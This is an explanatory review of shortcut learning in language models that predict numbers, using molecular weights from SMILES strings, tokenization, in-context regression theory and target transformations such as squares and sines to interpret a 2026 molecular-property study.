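# Shortcut learning when language models predict numbers, and what transformed target values reveal

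## Background: how language models predict numbers, and what a shortcut is

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model scores well on the usual test by using a rule that stops working when conditions change. Researchers developed the idea in work on image recognition and reading tests, and have since applied it to language models that predict numbers. *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression* (2026) reports that seven large language models predicted molecular weights from text formulas almost perfectly, but did worse when the same weights were transformed by a nonlinear function.

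The study attributes the near-perfect scores to shortcut cues. That may well be right, but a model can fail to predict a squared weight for other reasons. It may have memorized the original values in training, failed to infer that the values were squared, or reached the right value but made an error writing out the longer number. Some transformed tasks are also harder for any method.

### How a language model writes a number

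A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are pieces of text often several characters long. The program that splits text into tokens is designed to compress ordinary writing and does not take place value into account. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) describes how model families split numbers differently. PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open GPT models have a separate token for each number of up to three digits. The molecular weight of morphine, 285.34, becomes six tokens under the first method, counting the decimal point, and three under the second. Neither method encodes magnitude, so the model has to learn from its training text that 153 is next to 154.

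The answer comes out one token at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token it knows, given the prompt and whatever it has written so far, and one of them becomes the next piece of the number. The probability of a whole number with tokens t₁ to t_K is therefore a product:

P(t₁, …, t_K | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × P(t_K | prompt, t₁, …, t_K₋₁)

A language model writes a number's largest digits first, so it must choose the hundreds digit before it has written the tens. How much of the number it must compute at once depends on how the number is split into tokens. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that a model with multi-digit tokens has to produce a sum such as 347 + 231 in a single pass through the network, whereas a model with single-digit tokens needs to produce only one digit per pass. Where the number is split also matters. Singh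 and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did arithmetic much better when commas forced the three-digit chunks to line up from the right. Those models are old now, but multi-digit tokens are still in use. A transformed value can be harder to write out, even for a model that has computed it correctly, because it can have more digits. For example, squaring morphine's molecular weight turns a five-digit value into a nine-digit one, 81418.9156.

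There are two common ways to make a language model predict numbers. One is in-context learning, in which the prompt contains worked examples, such as molecules with their values, and ends with a molecule whose value is missing. The model's parameters do not change. Each example is called a "shot", so a 60-shot prompt contains 60 examples. How well in-context learning works depends on what the examples have in common. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* gave models samples from known families of functions and compared the models' errors with those of two reference methods, a statistical method that comes close to the best achievable error and a crude rule that copies the value of the nearest example. The family of functions strongly influenced how fast the models' error fell as examples were added.

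The other way is further training on pairs of inputs and numbers, which does change the parameters. Developers can then choose how the model writes numbers. In *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025), the model writes a sign, an exponent and then the digits, so 72.5 becomes plus, an exponent of minus one, and 7, 2, 5. Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, found that number-writing components of this general type, properly tuned, match conventional ones on standard prediction tasks. They do so even though the usual training objective, cross-entropy, depends on the probability given to the correct token and not on numerical distance. Giving too little probability to the first digit of 285.34 incurs the same penalty as giving equally little to the last, though an error in the first digit can change the number by a hundred and an error in the last by a hundredth. Chen, Tang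 and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token-level Supervision*, added a training signal computed on the complete number and got more accurate predictions than with token-level training.

### Molecules as lines of text

Chemists often store molecules in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule as a line of text. The rules in the EPA's *SMILES Notation Tutorial* (2012), a guide from the US environmental agency, are short. Letters stand for atoms, and the string normally omits hydrogen. An equals sign marks a double bond, a pair of matching digits marks the two atoms that close a ring, and lower-case letters mark an aromatic ring such as benzene's. Three short molecules and one long one show the result:

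| Molecule | SMILES | Characters | Molecular weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanol | CCO | 3 | 46.07 |
| Carbon dioxide | O=C=O | 5 | 44.01 |
| Benzene | c1ccccc1 | 8 | 78.11 |
| Morphine | Oc1ccc2CC(N3C)C4C=CC(O)C5Oc1c2C45CC3 | 36 | 285.34 |

Regression means predicting a number, called the target, from an input. Here the input is the string and the target is the weight. Suppose a model is given CCO, the string for ethanol, and outputs 46.07. It may have recalled the value from training, which is quite likely for such a common substance. Or it may have used a surface cue, a feature of the text that can be read off without working out what the text describes, such as the string's length or the number of Cs in it. Structural reasoning would mean predicting from the parts of the molecule and how they connect. The string shows two carbons and one oxygen, and the six hydrogens it leaves out follow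 from the number of bonds each atom forms.

Length is a good cue for weight because more atoms usually need more characters. A cue-only baseline, a simple statistical model that receives only cues like length, can measure how well they predict weight. But a longer string can represent a lighter molecule. Ethylene (C=C) weighs 28.05 and ethane (CC) weighs 30.07, because ethylene has a double bond in place of two hydrogens. Length also depends on spelling, since one molecule can have several valid strings. Ethanol can be written with three characters as CCO or with five as C(O)C.

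Molecular weight is a slightly odd target for testing structural reasoning, because it doesn't depend on how the atoms are arranged. A correct count of the atoms is enough to predict it, including the hydrogens that notation like COC leaves out. Dimethyl ether (COC) has the same atoms as ethanol, and so the same weight, but ethanol boils at 78 °C while dimethyl ether is a gas at room temperature. Predicting boiling points therefore requires knowing how the atoms are connected.

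### Where the idea of a shortcut comes from

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of shortcuts. It groups several older observations under one name, including "dataset bias" and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner. The paper's toy example is a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout. When position no longer indicates the shape, its accuracy falls to chance, because it had learned the positions and ignored the shapes.

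Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested groups. Only some rules fit the training data, and only some of those also work on new data drawn in the same way. This last group includes both the intended rule (shape) and a shortcut (position), but only the intended rule keeps working when the data change systematically. An ordinary test uses new data that resemble the training data, so we cannot tell from a high score which rule a model has learned.

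Researchers still lack a single formal definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) lists three in use: a feature that fails when the data shift, a feature whose link with the answer is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes can upset. The first comes from Geirhos and colleagues and suits numerical prediction best, since string length tracks molecular weight for a physical reason and becomes a problem only on data where it no longer does.

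A network can settle on the worse rule because its cue predicts the target well, but also because the cue is easy to use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial data with two features, one correct 90% of the time and one correct 85% of the time, and made the weaker feature 64 times larger in the input. Their networks relied on the weaker feature more than an optimal classifier would. These networks were small and very different from a language model reading SMILES, but string length is among the easiest features to extract.

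A well-known example of shortcut learning in language comes from natural language inference, where a model predicts whether the first of two sentences implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models predicted yes whenever all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. The standard training set encouraged this because 2,158 of its examples fit the rule and only 261 broke it. The researchers wrote test pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer, such as "The actor was paid by the judge" followed by "The actor paid the judge". Four models that did well on the standard test mostly scored under 10% on these pairs, where guessing gives 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object.

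Later models do far better on the same traps. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested GPT-4 on them without examples. It scored 100% on the word-overlap pairs, but only 73.5% where the second sentence was a continuous stretch of the first. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight recent models on newly written sentence pairs. When they deleted every noun, all eight kept more of their above-chance performance on pairs in the old benchmark's style, which contain tell-tale function words, than on pairs written without such cues. This shows that the models use the cues, but with the nouns left in, they also scored 93–98% on the cue-free pairs. A model can therefore use a shortcut when one is available and still be able to do the task without it.

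A model can also pick up a shortcut from the examples in its prompt, without any training on them. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) inserted a meaningless trigger, such as the word "movie", into prompt examples that shared one label, then added the trigger to test items with a different label. Accuracy for the larger of their two GPT-2 models fell from 63% to 22% on one set of film reviews, well below guessing. GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, but the same mechanism is relevant when a prompt contains example molecules, because those examples can supply a misleading rule.

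All of these experiments alter the inputs. A target transformation instead applies one fixed function to every target value, in both the examples and the test, and leaves the inputs unchanged. String length is then exactly as easy to read as before, but it may track the new target better or worse than it tracked the original.

### Measuring error and correlation

Three measures recur in this work. Mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and target. For n items with predictions pᵢ and targets yᵢ,

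MAE = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − yᵢ|

It is in the units of the target, and zero is perfect. Pearson correlation asks how closely the points lie along a straight line:

r = Σ (pᵢ − p̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ (pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

where p̄ and ȳ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1. Predictions that are all exactly 20 units too high have a Pearson correlation of 1 and a mean absolute error of 20, which is a good reason to look at both. Rank correlation (here Spearman's version) replaces each value by its position in the sorted list and then computes Pearson on the positions, so that only order counts.

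A transformation affects the measures differently. An affine transformation multiplies each value by a constant and adds a constant. A monotone one keeps the order of the values, as squaring does for positive numbers, or reverses it. A non-monotone one, such as the sine, rises and falls, so different original values can map to the same new value.

When the same function is applied to both predictions and targets, mean absolute error stays the same if the function only adds a constant or flips the sign. Multiplying by a constant scales the error by that constant's absolute value, and a curved function scales different errors differently. For example, if a model predicts a molecular weight one unit too low, squaring both values turns that error into 91.14 for ethanol and 569.68 for morphine. Raw errors before and after a transformation are therefore not comparable. Pearson correlation keeps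 its magnitude under any affine transformation with a nonzero multiplier, such as a change of units. Only affine transformations guarantee this, although a curved one may change the correlation little on a particular dataset. Rank correlation keeps its magnitude under every strictly monotone transformation, curved or straight.

The same rules hold for correlation when only one side changes, as when a researcher compares string length with a transformed weight, except that an order-reversing function then flips the sign. Here is length against weight for the four molecules in the table above:

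| Function applied to the weight w | Kind | Pearson | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.998 | 0.8 |
| 2w + 10 | affine | 0.998 | 0.8 |
| w² | monotone | 0.996 | 0.8 |
| 1/w | monotone, order reversed | −0.918 | −0.8 |
| sin(w), in radians | non-monotone | 0.06 | −0.2 |

Four molecules are far too few to draw any conclusions about chemistry, and morphine largely determines the values in the Pearson column because it is so much heavier than the rest. The rank column stays at 0.8 in absolute value because length puts only one pair, ethanol and carbon dioxide, in the wrong order, and no strictly monotone function can change that.

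## Theory: what transforming the target changes and what it leaves in place

In one family of molecules, the straight-chain alkanes, string length predicts molecular weight without any error. Each alkane is a row of carbon atoms with hydrogens attached. In SMILES, propane is CCC, butane is CCCC, pentane is CCCCC and hexane is CCCCCC. A chain of n carbons has 2n + 2 hydrogens. A carbon atom weighs 12.011 and a hydrogen atom 1.008, so the weight is

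w(n) = 12.011n + 1.008(2n + 2) = 14.027n + 2.016

The string also has n letters, one for each carbon. A model that counts letters and a model that adds up atomic masses give identical answers, so an ordinary test on alkanes cannot distinguish them. Transforming the molecular weights is a less decisive way to separate them than it first seems.

### Two simple rules, before and after a transformation

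Suppose a prompt gives the values for propane to hexane and asks for heptane, which has seven carbons. A simple approach is to fit a straight line to value against length. Writing yₙ for the target of the chain with n carbons, the least-squares line through the four examples predicts

y₇ ≈ y₆ + ½(y₅ − y₃)

For the untransformed weights this gives 100.205, exactly the right answer. Another simple approach is to average the neighbours on either side. The average of propane's and pentane's weights is 58.124, exactly butane's weight. Averaging similar examples is also a realistic strategy. In *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) prompted the model to find similar molecules among the examples and take a weighted average of their values.

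Here is what happens to both rules when a function g replaces every weight w by g(w):

| g(w) | Propane | Butane | Pentane | Hexane | Heptane, true | Heptane, by the line | Butane, by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 44.10 | 58.12 | 72.15 | 86.18 | 100.21 | 100.21 | 58.12 |
| 2w + 10 | 98.19 | 126.25 | 154.30 | 182.36 | 210.41 | 210.41 | 126.25 |
| ln w | 3.79 | 4.06 | 4.28 | 4.46 | 4.61 | 4.70 | 4.03 |
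| w² | 1944.55 | 3378.40 | 5205.77 | 7426.65 | 10041.04 | 9057.26 | 3575.16 |
| remainder of w after division by 10 | 4.10 | 8.12 | 2.15 | 6.18 | 0.21 | 5.21 | 3.12 |
| sin w, in radians | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.11 | −0.98 | −0.32 | −0.98 | 0.11 |

The affine map does no damage, for a reason that applies well beyond alkanes. Both rules predict a weighted sum of the example targets, Σ aᵢyᵢ. The weights aᵢ depend only on the inputs, and they add up to one. An affine map therefore passes straight through:

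Σ aᵢ(αyᵢ + β) = α Σ aᵢyᵢ + β

An affine map multiplies any error the rule made before by α. Busch and colleagues therefore disguised the values in their experiments with an affine map, which hides familiar numbers and leaves the task equally difficult.

With a curved function, the weighted sum of the transformed values is no longer the transform of the weighted sum. For the square, writing h for the step of 14.027 between neighbours,

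½[(w − h)² + (w + h)²] − w² = h² ≈ 197

The average is too high by about 197 at every n. That is 5.8% of butane's squared weight, but only 0.25% of the squared weight of a 20-carbon chain. Because the error is constant, the Pearson correlation between the averages and the true values is exactly 1. The logarithm curves in the opposite direction, so the average is too low, by 0.030 for butane and 0.005 for a 10-carbon chain.

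The remainder and the sine do more harm. Averaging the remainders is either exactly right or wrong by exactly 5, because dropping the tens changes the average of two numbers by a multiple of 5. It is wrong for butane, pentane, hexane and heptane, and right for octane. For the sine,

½[sin(w − h) + sin(w + h)] = cos(h) sin(w) ≈ 0.11 sin(w)

so the average is always 11% of the correct value. Oddly, the correlation is still 1 here, an accident of the even spacing of the alkanes that would not survive on a mixed set of molecules.

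### The cue still determines the new target

Transforming the target does not remove the information in the string's length. If the target is a function of the cue, y = f(cue), then the transformed target, g(y) = g(f(cue)), is also a function of the cue, though the relation is no longer an easy one to learn.

A slightly richer rule can restore the shortcut. The squared weight of an alkane is 196.757n² + 56.557n + 4.064, so a model that uses the length n and its square can predict it perfectly without any chemistry. The sine also follows an exact rule, in which each value is 0.22 times the previous one, minus the one before that. A model that predicts squared weights well may therefore still be counting letters. Poor predictions don't rule out real chemistry on the original weights either, because a model that correctly adds up the atomic masses also has to apply g to the sum.

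For most molecules the cue is only approximate, and then the kind of transformation matters. A strictly monotone function sends each original value to its own new value, so it loses nothing: length is exactly as informative about w² as about w. A non-monotone function can destroy nearly all of what an approximate cue offers. Suppose length predicts the weight with normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. The best prediction of sin(w) from length is then

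e^(−σ²/2) × sin(predicted weight)

The factor falls from 0.61 at σ = 1 to 0.01 at σ = 3, where the cue is practically useless. The remainder after division by 10 behaves similarly. A 5% error in an estimate of morphine's weight is 14 units, so the estimate carries almost no information about the last digit before the decimal point.

A fast-varying function penalizes rough cues more than exact calculation, but it also penalizes small errors in the calculation. A model that works through butane's structure but misses one hydrogen gets a sine of 0.54 instead of 1.00.

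### Five reasons for a lower score

A simple cue rule is only one possible reason for a lower score, and several reasons can apply at once. The reasons lead to different predictions.

| Cause of the lower score | Affine map | Curved monotone map | Non-monotone map | Would telling the model g help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A simple cue rule no longer fits | No loss | Regular errors, order mostly kept | Large loss | Yes, as far as the cue is accurate |
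| A recalled value or formula no longer answers the question | Loss, unless the model works out g | Loss, unless the model works out g | Large loss | Yes, most for well-known molecules |
| The model cannot infer g from the examples | Small loss | Some loss, less with more examples | Large loss | Yes, almost completely |
| The model has trouble computing or writing the new number | Depends on the arithmetic and digits | Depends on the arithmetic and digits | Large for the sine, small for the remainder | Little, but a calculator would |
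| The new task is harder for every method | No loss | Some loss | Large loss, for conventional models too | Only for methods that can use the information |

If the model fits a cue-based rule to the examples, its errors should follow a recognizable pattern. When the targets are squared, it should overestimate interpolated values and underestimate extrapolated ones, as in the alkane table. This pattern is better evidence of a shortcut than a drop in the average score. Telling the model g gives limited information, because a model that knows the targets are squares can recover while still using length. It can take square roots, fit its line to the original weights and square the answer. Recovery is more limited with the sine or the remainder, because doing well on these requires knowing the weight to within a unit or so, and a rough cue is not that precise.

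A model that remembers butane's weight, 58.12, and writes it down is wrong when the target is 2w + 10, whereas a line fitted to the examples is still right. An affine map is therefore the most useful single test for recall. However, a strong model may also remember the weights of the example molecules and work out g by comparing them with the values in the prompt, and two remembered examples are enough if g is affine. Busch and colleagues saw the stronger models do this with well-known boiling points, even when the values had been inverted and rescaled. A model that relies on recall should also score better on famous molecules than on obscure ones, and should succeed without examples once it has been told g.

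To infer g from examples, a model needs the original values and has to search through possible functions, and sometimes more than one function fits the examples. For instance, sin(0.1041w + 1.806) agrees with sin(w) on every straight-chain alkane, because their weights are evenly spaced. For ethanol, the two functions give 0.31 and 0.87 respectively. A model that had seen only alkanes and chose the first function would be wrong about ethanol even if its chemistry was correct. If inferring g is the main problem, telling the model g should fix it. Asking the model to name g is a weaker check, because Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, found that models' explanations of their numerical predictions sometimes disagreed with the numbers they gave.

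How hard it is to calculate or write the transformed number depends less on the shape of g than on the digits. Multiplying by 17.389 is an affine map, but it is hard to do without writing out the steps. The remainder after division by 10 is non-monotone, but a model that has written 285.34 only has to delete the 28. The remainder is therefore a good test when the researcher also tells the model g, because it takes almost no calculation from the exact weight but cannot be worked out from a rough estimate. The sine is much harder to calculate, since for morphine the model must first subtract 45 full turns of 2π.

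There is good evidence that a model can hold numerical information internally that its answer does not reflect. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked models questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. Seven small open models answered correctly only 50–70% of the time, yet a linear classifier applied to the same models' internal activity picked the larger number with over 90% accuracy. The larger GPT-4.1 answered 94% correctly, so the gap may be much narrower in strong models. Choosing between two numbers is also a different task from writing out a new one. Yuchi and colleagues could also estimate a number's size from one model's activity, with a typical error of 2.3%. For morphine that is about 6.6 units, which is precise enough for a rough logarithm but not for the sine, because the error is slightly more than a full cycle.

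The last cause, general difficulty, is the easiest to check. If the transformed task is harder for any method, conventional statistical models trained on the same examples should also do worse. *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression* reports that such models declined less than the language models, which suggests that difficulty doesn't fully explain the language models' decline in that study. A conventional model can't use a sentence stating what g is, so the researcher has to undo g instead. This is possible for the square of a weight but not for the sine, because many weights have the same sine.

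### In-context regression in small transformers

The alkane example assumed that a model fits lines or takes averages. Researchers have studied in theory whether transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, do this. A transformer alternates attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the input, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

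In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers only on sequences of numbers. In the main experiments, each input was a list of eight numbers and the target was a weighted sum of them. The coefficients changed from one sequence to the next, so the model had to work them out from the examples.

Attention suits this job well. Consider gradient descent, which improves a set of coefficients in small steps that reduce the squared error. If the coefficients start at zero, then after one step of size η the prediction for a new input x is

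2η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x)

where xᵢ · x multiplies the two inputs entry by entry and adds up the results. Each example's target counts in proportion to how well its input matches the new one, and attention is a mechanism for computing sums of just this form. Akyürek and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out a gradient step on one example. They proved the same for a step of ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalizes large coefficients. Stacking more layers gives more steps.

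Those proofs show only what a transformer can do with suitably chosen parameters, so the researchers compared trained models with textbook methods to see what training produces. The predictions of a 16-layer model were very close to those of ordinary least squares, and much further from those of nearest-neighbour averaging. Among shallower models, those with one layer were closest to a single gradient step, and those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression. The researchers could also recover the coefficients from the 16-layer model's internal activity at around the twelfth layer.

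Later work disagrees about the exact algorithm. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a single gradient step is the best that one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention, can do on such tasks. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that full transformers learn a faster method that also uses the curvature of the error. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer that computes the exact least-squares answer directly, and finds the same construction in a trained model. This disagreement matters little for target transformations, because least squares, ridge regression and gradient steps from zero all predict weighted sums of the example targets. With any of these methods, multiplying every target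 by a constant multiplies every prediction by the same constant. Adding a constant to every target shifts every prediction by that constant only if the weights sum to one, as they do for least squares with an intercept.

Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) raise a more serious objection in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*. They trained over 30 small transformers on functions of the form ax + b. The models were nearly perfect on functions like those in training but failed on steeper ones. When the spread of the coefficients was ten times wider than in training, a 12-layer model had a mean squared error of 73.5, compared with 4.0 for averaging the three nearest examples and zero for least squares. The models' outputs seemed unable to go beyond certain limits, usually close to the largest and smallest values in training. Naim and colleagues conclude that the models were not doing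 linear regression at all. That seems too strong for inputs within the familiar range, where the models closely match least squares, but the failure outside it means that even an affine map can worsen a model's predictions if it moves the targets into an unfamiliar range.

### Why nonlinear targets are harder

A linear method can fit a curve if it gets the right inputs. For example, the squared weight of an alkane with n carbon atoms is a linear function of n and n², so a linear method can fit it when given both. The theory of nonlinear in-context learning is mostly about where in the network these extra inputs come from.

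*On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan, 2025) proves that linear attention by itself never beats the best linear predictor on a nonlinear target, however many layers it has. Feed-forward layers solve this problem by multiplying inputs together, so that attention can run its usual regression on the products. *Understanding In-Context Learning for Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a different kind of attention can compute the powers x, x², x³ and so on itself and pass them to a final layer that approximates least squares.

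Squaring the target makes it harder to learn because there are more coefficients to fit, especially when there are many inputs. With one input, a quadratic has three coefficients and a line has two, so squaring the weight should have little effect on a model that uses length alone. With 20 inputs, such as counts of 20 different characters, a general quadratic has 231 coefficients and a linear function has 21. Sixty examples are plenty to determine the linear function but far too few to determine the quadratic. In the construction by Sun and colleagues, the error falls in proportion to the number of examples but grows with the square of the number of inputs.

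A model needs fewer examples if training has already narrowed down the kind of function likely to appear. *Pretrained transformer efficiently learns low-dimensional target functions in-context* (Oko, Song and colleagues, 2024) studies targets that are an unknown curve applied to a weighted sum of the inputs. This is very close to transformed molecular weight, which is g applied to a weighted sum of atom counts. A method that uses only the prompt needs at least roughly as many examples as there are input variables. A transformer trained on many related tasks needs far fewer, because it has learned which weighted sums tend to occur. The number it needs still rises steeply with the degree of the polynomial that describes the curve. That degree is two for a square but very high for a sine that completes many cycles. The theorem treats the degree as a small fixed number, so it provides little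 information about such a sine.

Smoothness is another common condition. The guarantee in *Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2025) covers functions that do not change too quickly. The remainder after division by 10 violates this condition because it drops from almost 10 to 0 at every multiple of 10. There is also some evidence for functions with an inverse. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) trained transformers on tasks that require recovering a hidden quantity from an observed value. The transformers succeeded with several curved functions that have an inverse, which the sine of a weight does not.

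### How far this applies to large language models

GPT-5 was not trained on endless sequences of random linear functions, so the theorems do not describe it directly. Experiments with pretrained models suggest that a curved target is not in itself a great obstacle. In 2024, Vacareanu and colleagues gave models examples of a rising line with waves on it, y = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100), for x between 0 and 100. Eight of the ten best methods on this task were language models, and Claude 3 Opus came first, ahead of conventional methods such as random forests. The same models did poorly when the targets came from randomly generated neural networks.

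The quicker of these two waves takes 33 units to complete a cycle, so 50 evenly spread examples would put about 17 on each cycle. The sine of a molecular weight in radians is much faster, completing a cycle every 6.28 units. It goes through 38 cycles between carbon dioxide and morphine, so 60 examples would provide fewer than two per cycle. A model that is very good at fitting curves to examples could still have no chance of predicting the sine unless it recognized the function.

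Pretrained models are also biased towards some kinds of function before they are given any examples. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* tested the Qwen-3 models and found that their errors were well below those from copying the nearest example, on both smooth and rough functions. So these models do more than look up similar cases. The same paper cites earlier work by Coda-Forno and colleagues in which GPT-3 was biased towards rising functions, though examples in the prompt could shift this bias. An affine map that reverses the order of the values might therefore make a model less accurate, even though least squares would fit the reversed values equally well. The scale of the numbers can matter too. Busch and colleagues report that GPT-5 did much better on one set of energies after they converted large negative values to a range from 0 to 100.

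The theory differs from a molecular prompt most in the input. The small transformers received lists of numbers, while a language model receives text and has to turn it into something it can run a regression on. Busch and colleagues liken a model that gets only disguised strings and values to a two-step statistical method, which counts the characters and then applies ridge regression. If that comparison is roughly right, it offers a simple explanation for the drop on transformed weights. Molecular weight is very nearly a linear function of character counts, since each letter for an atom adds a more or less fixed amount. Its square involves the product of every pair of counts, so a model could predict the weight well and its square badly using the same method.

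The theory also covers only a single pass through the network. A language model that writes out its working can still count the carbons, calculate 14.027n + 2.016 and apply g as a separate step.

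## The molecular-weight experiment

Chan Young Joe, Kyungwoo Song and Rakwoo Chang published the molecular-weight experiment in the *Journal of Computational Chemistry* in January 2026, under the title *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression*. They tested seven language models on 56 transformed tasks designed to be "functional out-of-distribution", which means roughly that the molecules are ordinary but the function linking them to the numbers is unfamiliar.

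The language models' near-perfect predictions got worse when nonlinear functions were applied to the target values. Conventional machine-learning models were less affected and became more accurate than the language models, which Joe and colleagues call a performance crossover.

Their abstract gives the direction of these results but not the scores, the number of examples, or the names of the models, functions and conventional methods. Busch and colleagues, who built on the study, add that it used computed values and orders of magnitude fewer examples than the 1,000 in their own longest prompts. Computed values contain no measurement error, so a perfect score was possible in principle. The seven models date from 2025 or earlier, given the publication date.

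### The crossover

By itself, a smaller decline is weak evidence of robustness, because a model that starts with a correlation of 0.80 on the original weights has less room to fall than one that starts at 0.99. The crossover is better evidence because it compares both kinds of model on the same transformed task, but the comparison is fair only if both learned from the same molecules. A conventional model trained on thousands of molecules could easily outperform a language model given 30, whether or not the language model uses a shortcut.

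Current language models can predict ordinary chemical properties much more accurately than conventional methods when both get the same few examples. Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, compared seven recent language models with eight conventional methods. With 30 examples, Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat all eight on each of four datasets. For lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a substance dissolves in fat rather than water, Claude's typical error was 0.60, against 1.17 for TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on artificial tables. The lead shrank with more examples. Between 30 and 1,000 examples, the language models' errors on lipophilicity fell by 18–37%, while those of TabPFN and another strong conventional method fell by 46–48%.

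Busch and colleagues take the slower improvement as a sign that the language models had already learned something about lipophilicity. Such prior knowledge could also explain the crossover. A language model has learned a lot about molecular weight before it is given any examples, while a conventional model has learned nothing about it. If the weights are squared and the language model doesn't detect this, its prior knowledge is useless. It then has to learn from the examples alone, as the conventional model does, and may have no advantage.

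### Predicting which tasks suit a language model

Joe and colleagues also looked for features of a task that predict which kind of model will do better. They found that two kinds of feature help: descriptors of how the target values are distributed, and the structure–activity landscape index, or SALI. Chemists use SALI in drug discovery to find pairs of molecules that are almost alike but differ sharply in their effects. Guha (2012), in *Exploring Uncharted Territories*, defines it for molecules i and j as

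SALI = |yᵢ − yⱼ| / (1 − sim(i, j))

where y is the property and sim is the structural similarity of the two molecules, from 0 to 1. The index is a slope, as Aldeghi, Graff and colleagues (2022) note in *Roughness of Molecular Property Landscapes and Its Impact on Modellability*. It measures how much the property changes per unit of distance between the molecules.

One common way to measure the similarity of two molecules, such as ethanol (CCO) and methoxyethane (CCOC), is to list the chains of bonded atoms in each, then divide the number of different chains they share by the number that occur in either. Ethanol has three different chains (C–C, C–O and C–C–O). Methoxyethane has the same three plus C–O–C and C–C–O–C. The similarity is 3/5, or 0.6, which matches the value that RDKit, a free chemistry toolkit, gives for this pair. The weights differ by 14.027, so SALI is 14.027 / (1 − 0.6) =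 35.07.

Here is the same calculation after each of several transformations:

| Target | Ethanol | Methoxyethane | SALI | SALI divided by the target's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 46.07 | 60.10 | 35.07 | 0.15 |
| w² | 2122.35 | 3611.53 | 3722.94 | 0.05 |
| ln w | 3.83 | 4.10 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| remainder of w after division by 10 | 6.07 | 0.10 | 14.93 | 1.49 |
| sin w, in radians | 0.87 | −0.39 | 3.16 | 1.58 |

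The similarity stays at 0.6 throughout. The raw index is in the units of the target, so multiplying every weight by ten would make the index ten times larger without making the task any harder. The last column corrects for this by dividing the index by the range of the target, assuming a dataset of molecules that weigh between 46.07 (ethanol) and 285.34 (morphine). After this correction, taking the sine makes this pair more than ten times as steep. Squaring makes it about a third as steep, but makes pairs of heavy molecules steeper. Near morphine, the same difference of 14.027 becomes 1.7 times as steep.

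Ethanol and dimethyl ether (COC) have a similarity of only 0.25, but they weigh the same, so their SALI is zero for the original weight and for every function of it. SALI is infinite when two molecules have different values but a similarity of 1. RDKit's default method counts chains of up to seven bonds, so it gives octane and nonane a similarity of 1, although their weights differ by 14.027. Guha replaced infinite values with the largest finite one in the dataset.

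A set of 60 molecules has 1,770 pairs, so a researcher needs a way to summarize them. *Exploring non-linear distance metrics in the structure–activity space* uses the distribution of all the pairwise values to describe a dataset, and each molecule's highest value to find the ones with sharp contrasts. Descriptors such as spread or skewness add information about the target values themselves. For example, squaring the weights stretches out the heavy end of the distribution, while the sines of widely spread weights cluster near 1 and −1. About 29% of the sines would be above 0.9 or below −0.9.

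Smooth tasks presumably favour language models and rough ones favour conventional models, although the abstract does not state the direction. Roughness also makes prediction harder for conventional models. Guha explains that most statistical methods are unlikely to predict very different values for two similar molecules. Aldeghi and colleagues developed a related index for whole datasets and compared it with the errors of five conventional methods on 55 tasks. On 12 datasets of drug behaviour and toxicity, the correlation between roughness and error was at least 0.88 for every method, but it was much weaker on some other datasets. If conventional models do outperform language models on rough tasks, roughness must hurt language models more.

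This would happen if the language models were averaging the values of similar molecules. A model that added up atomic masses and then applied the function would have no particular trouble with a steep pair. The link with SALI is therefore consistent with interpolation, but it could also arise because steep functions like the sine tend to be hard to calculate. The remainder could separate these explanations because it is almost as steep as the sine for ethanol and methoxyethane but easier to calculate. Given the weight, a model only has to drop the leading digits.

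The selection rule needs testing on new properties before chemists use it as a guide. Fifty-six tasks are few to derive a rule from, especially if they share molecules or functions and so are not independent.

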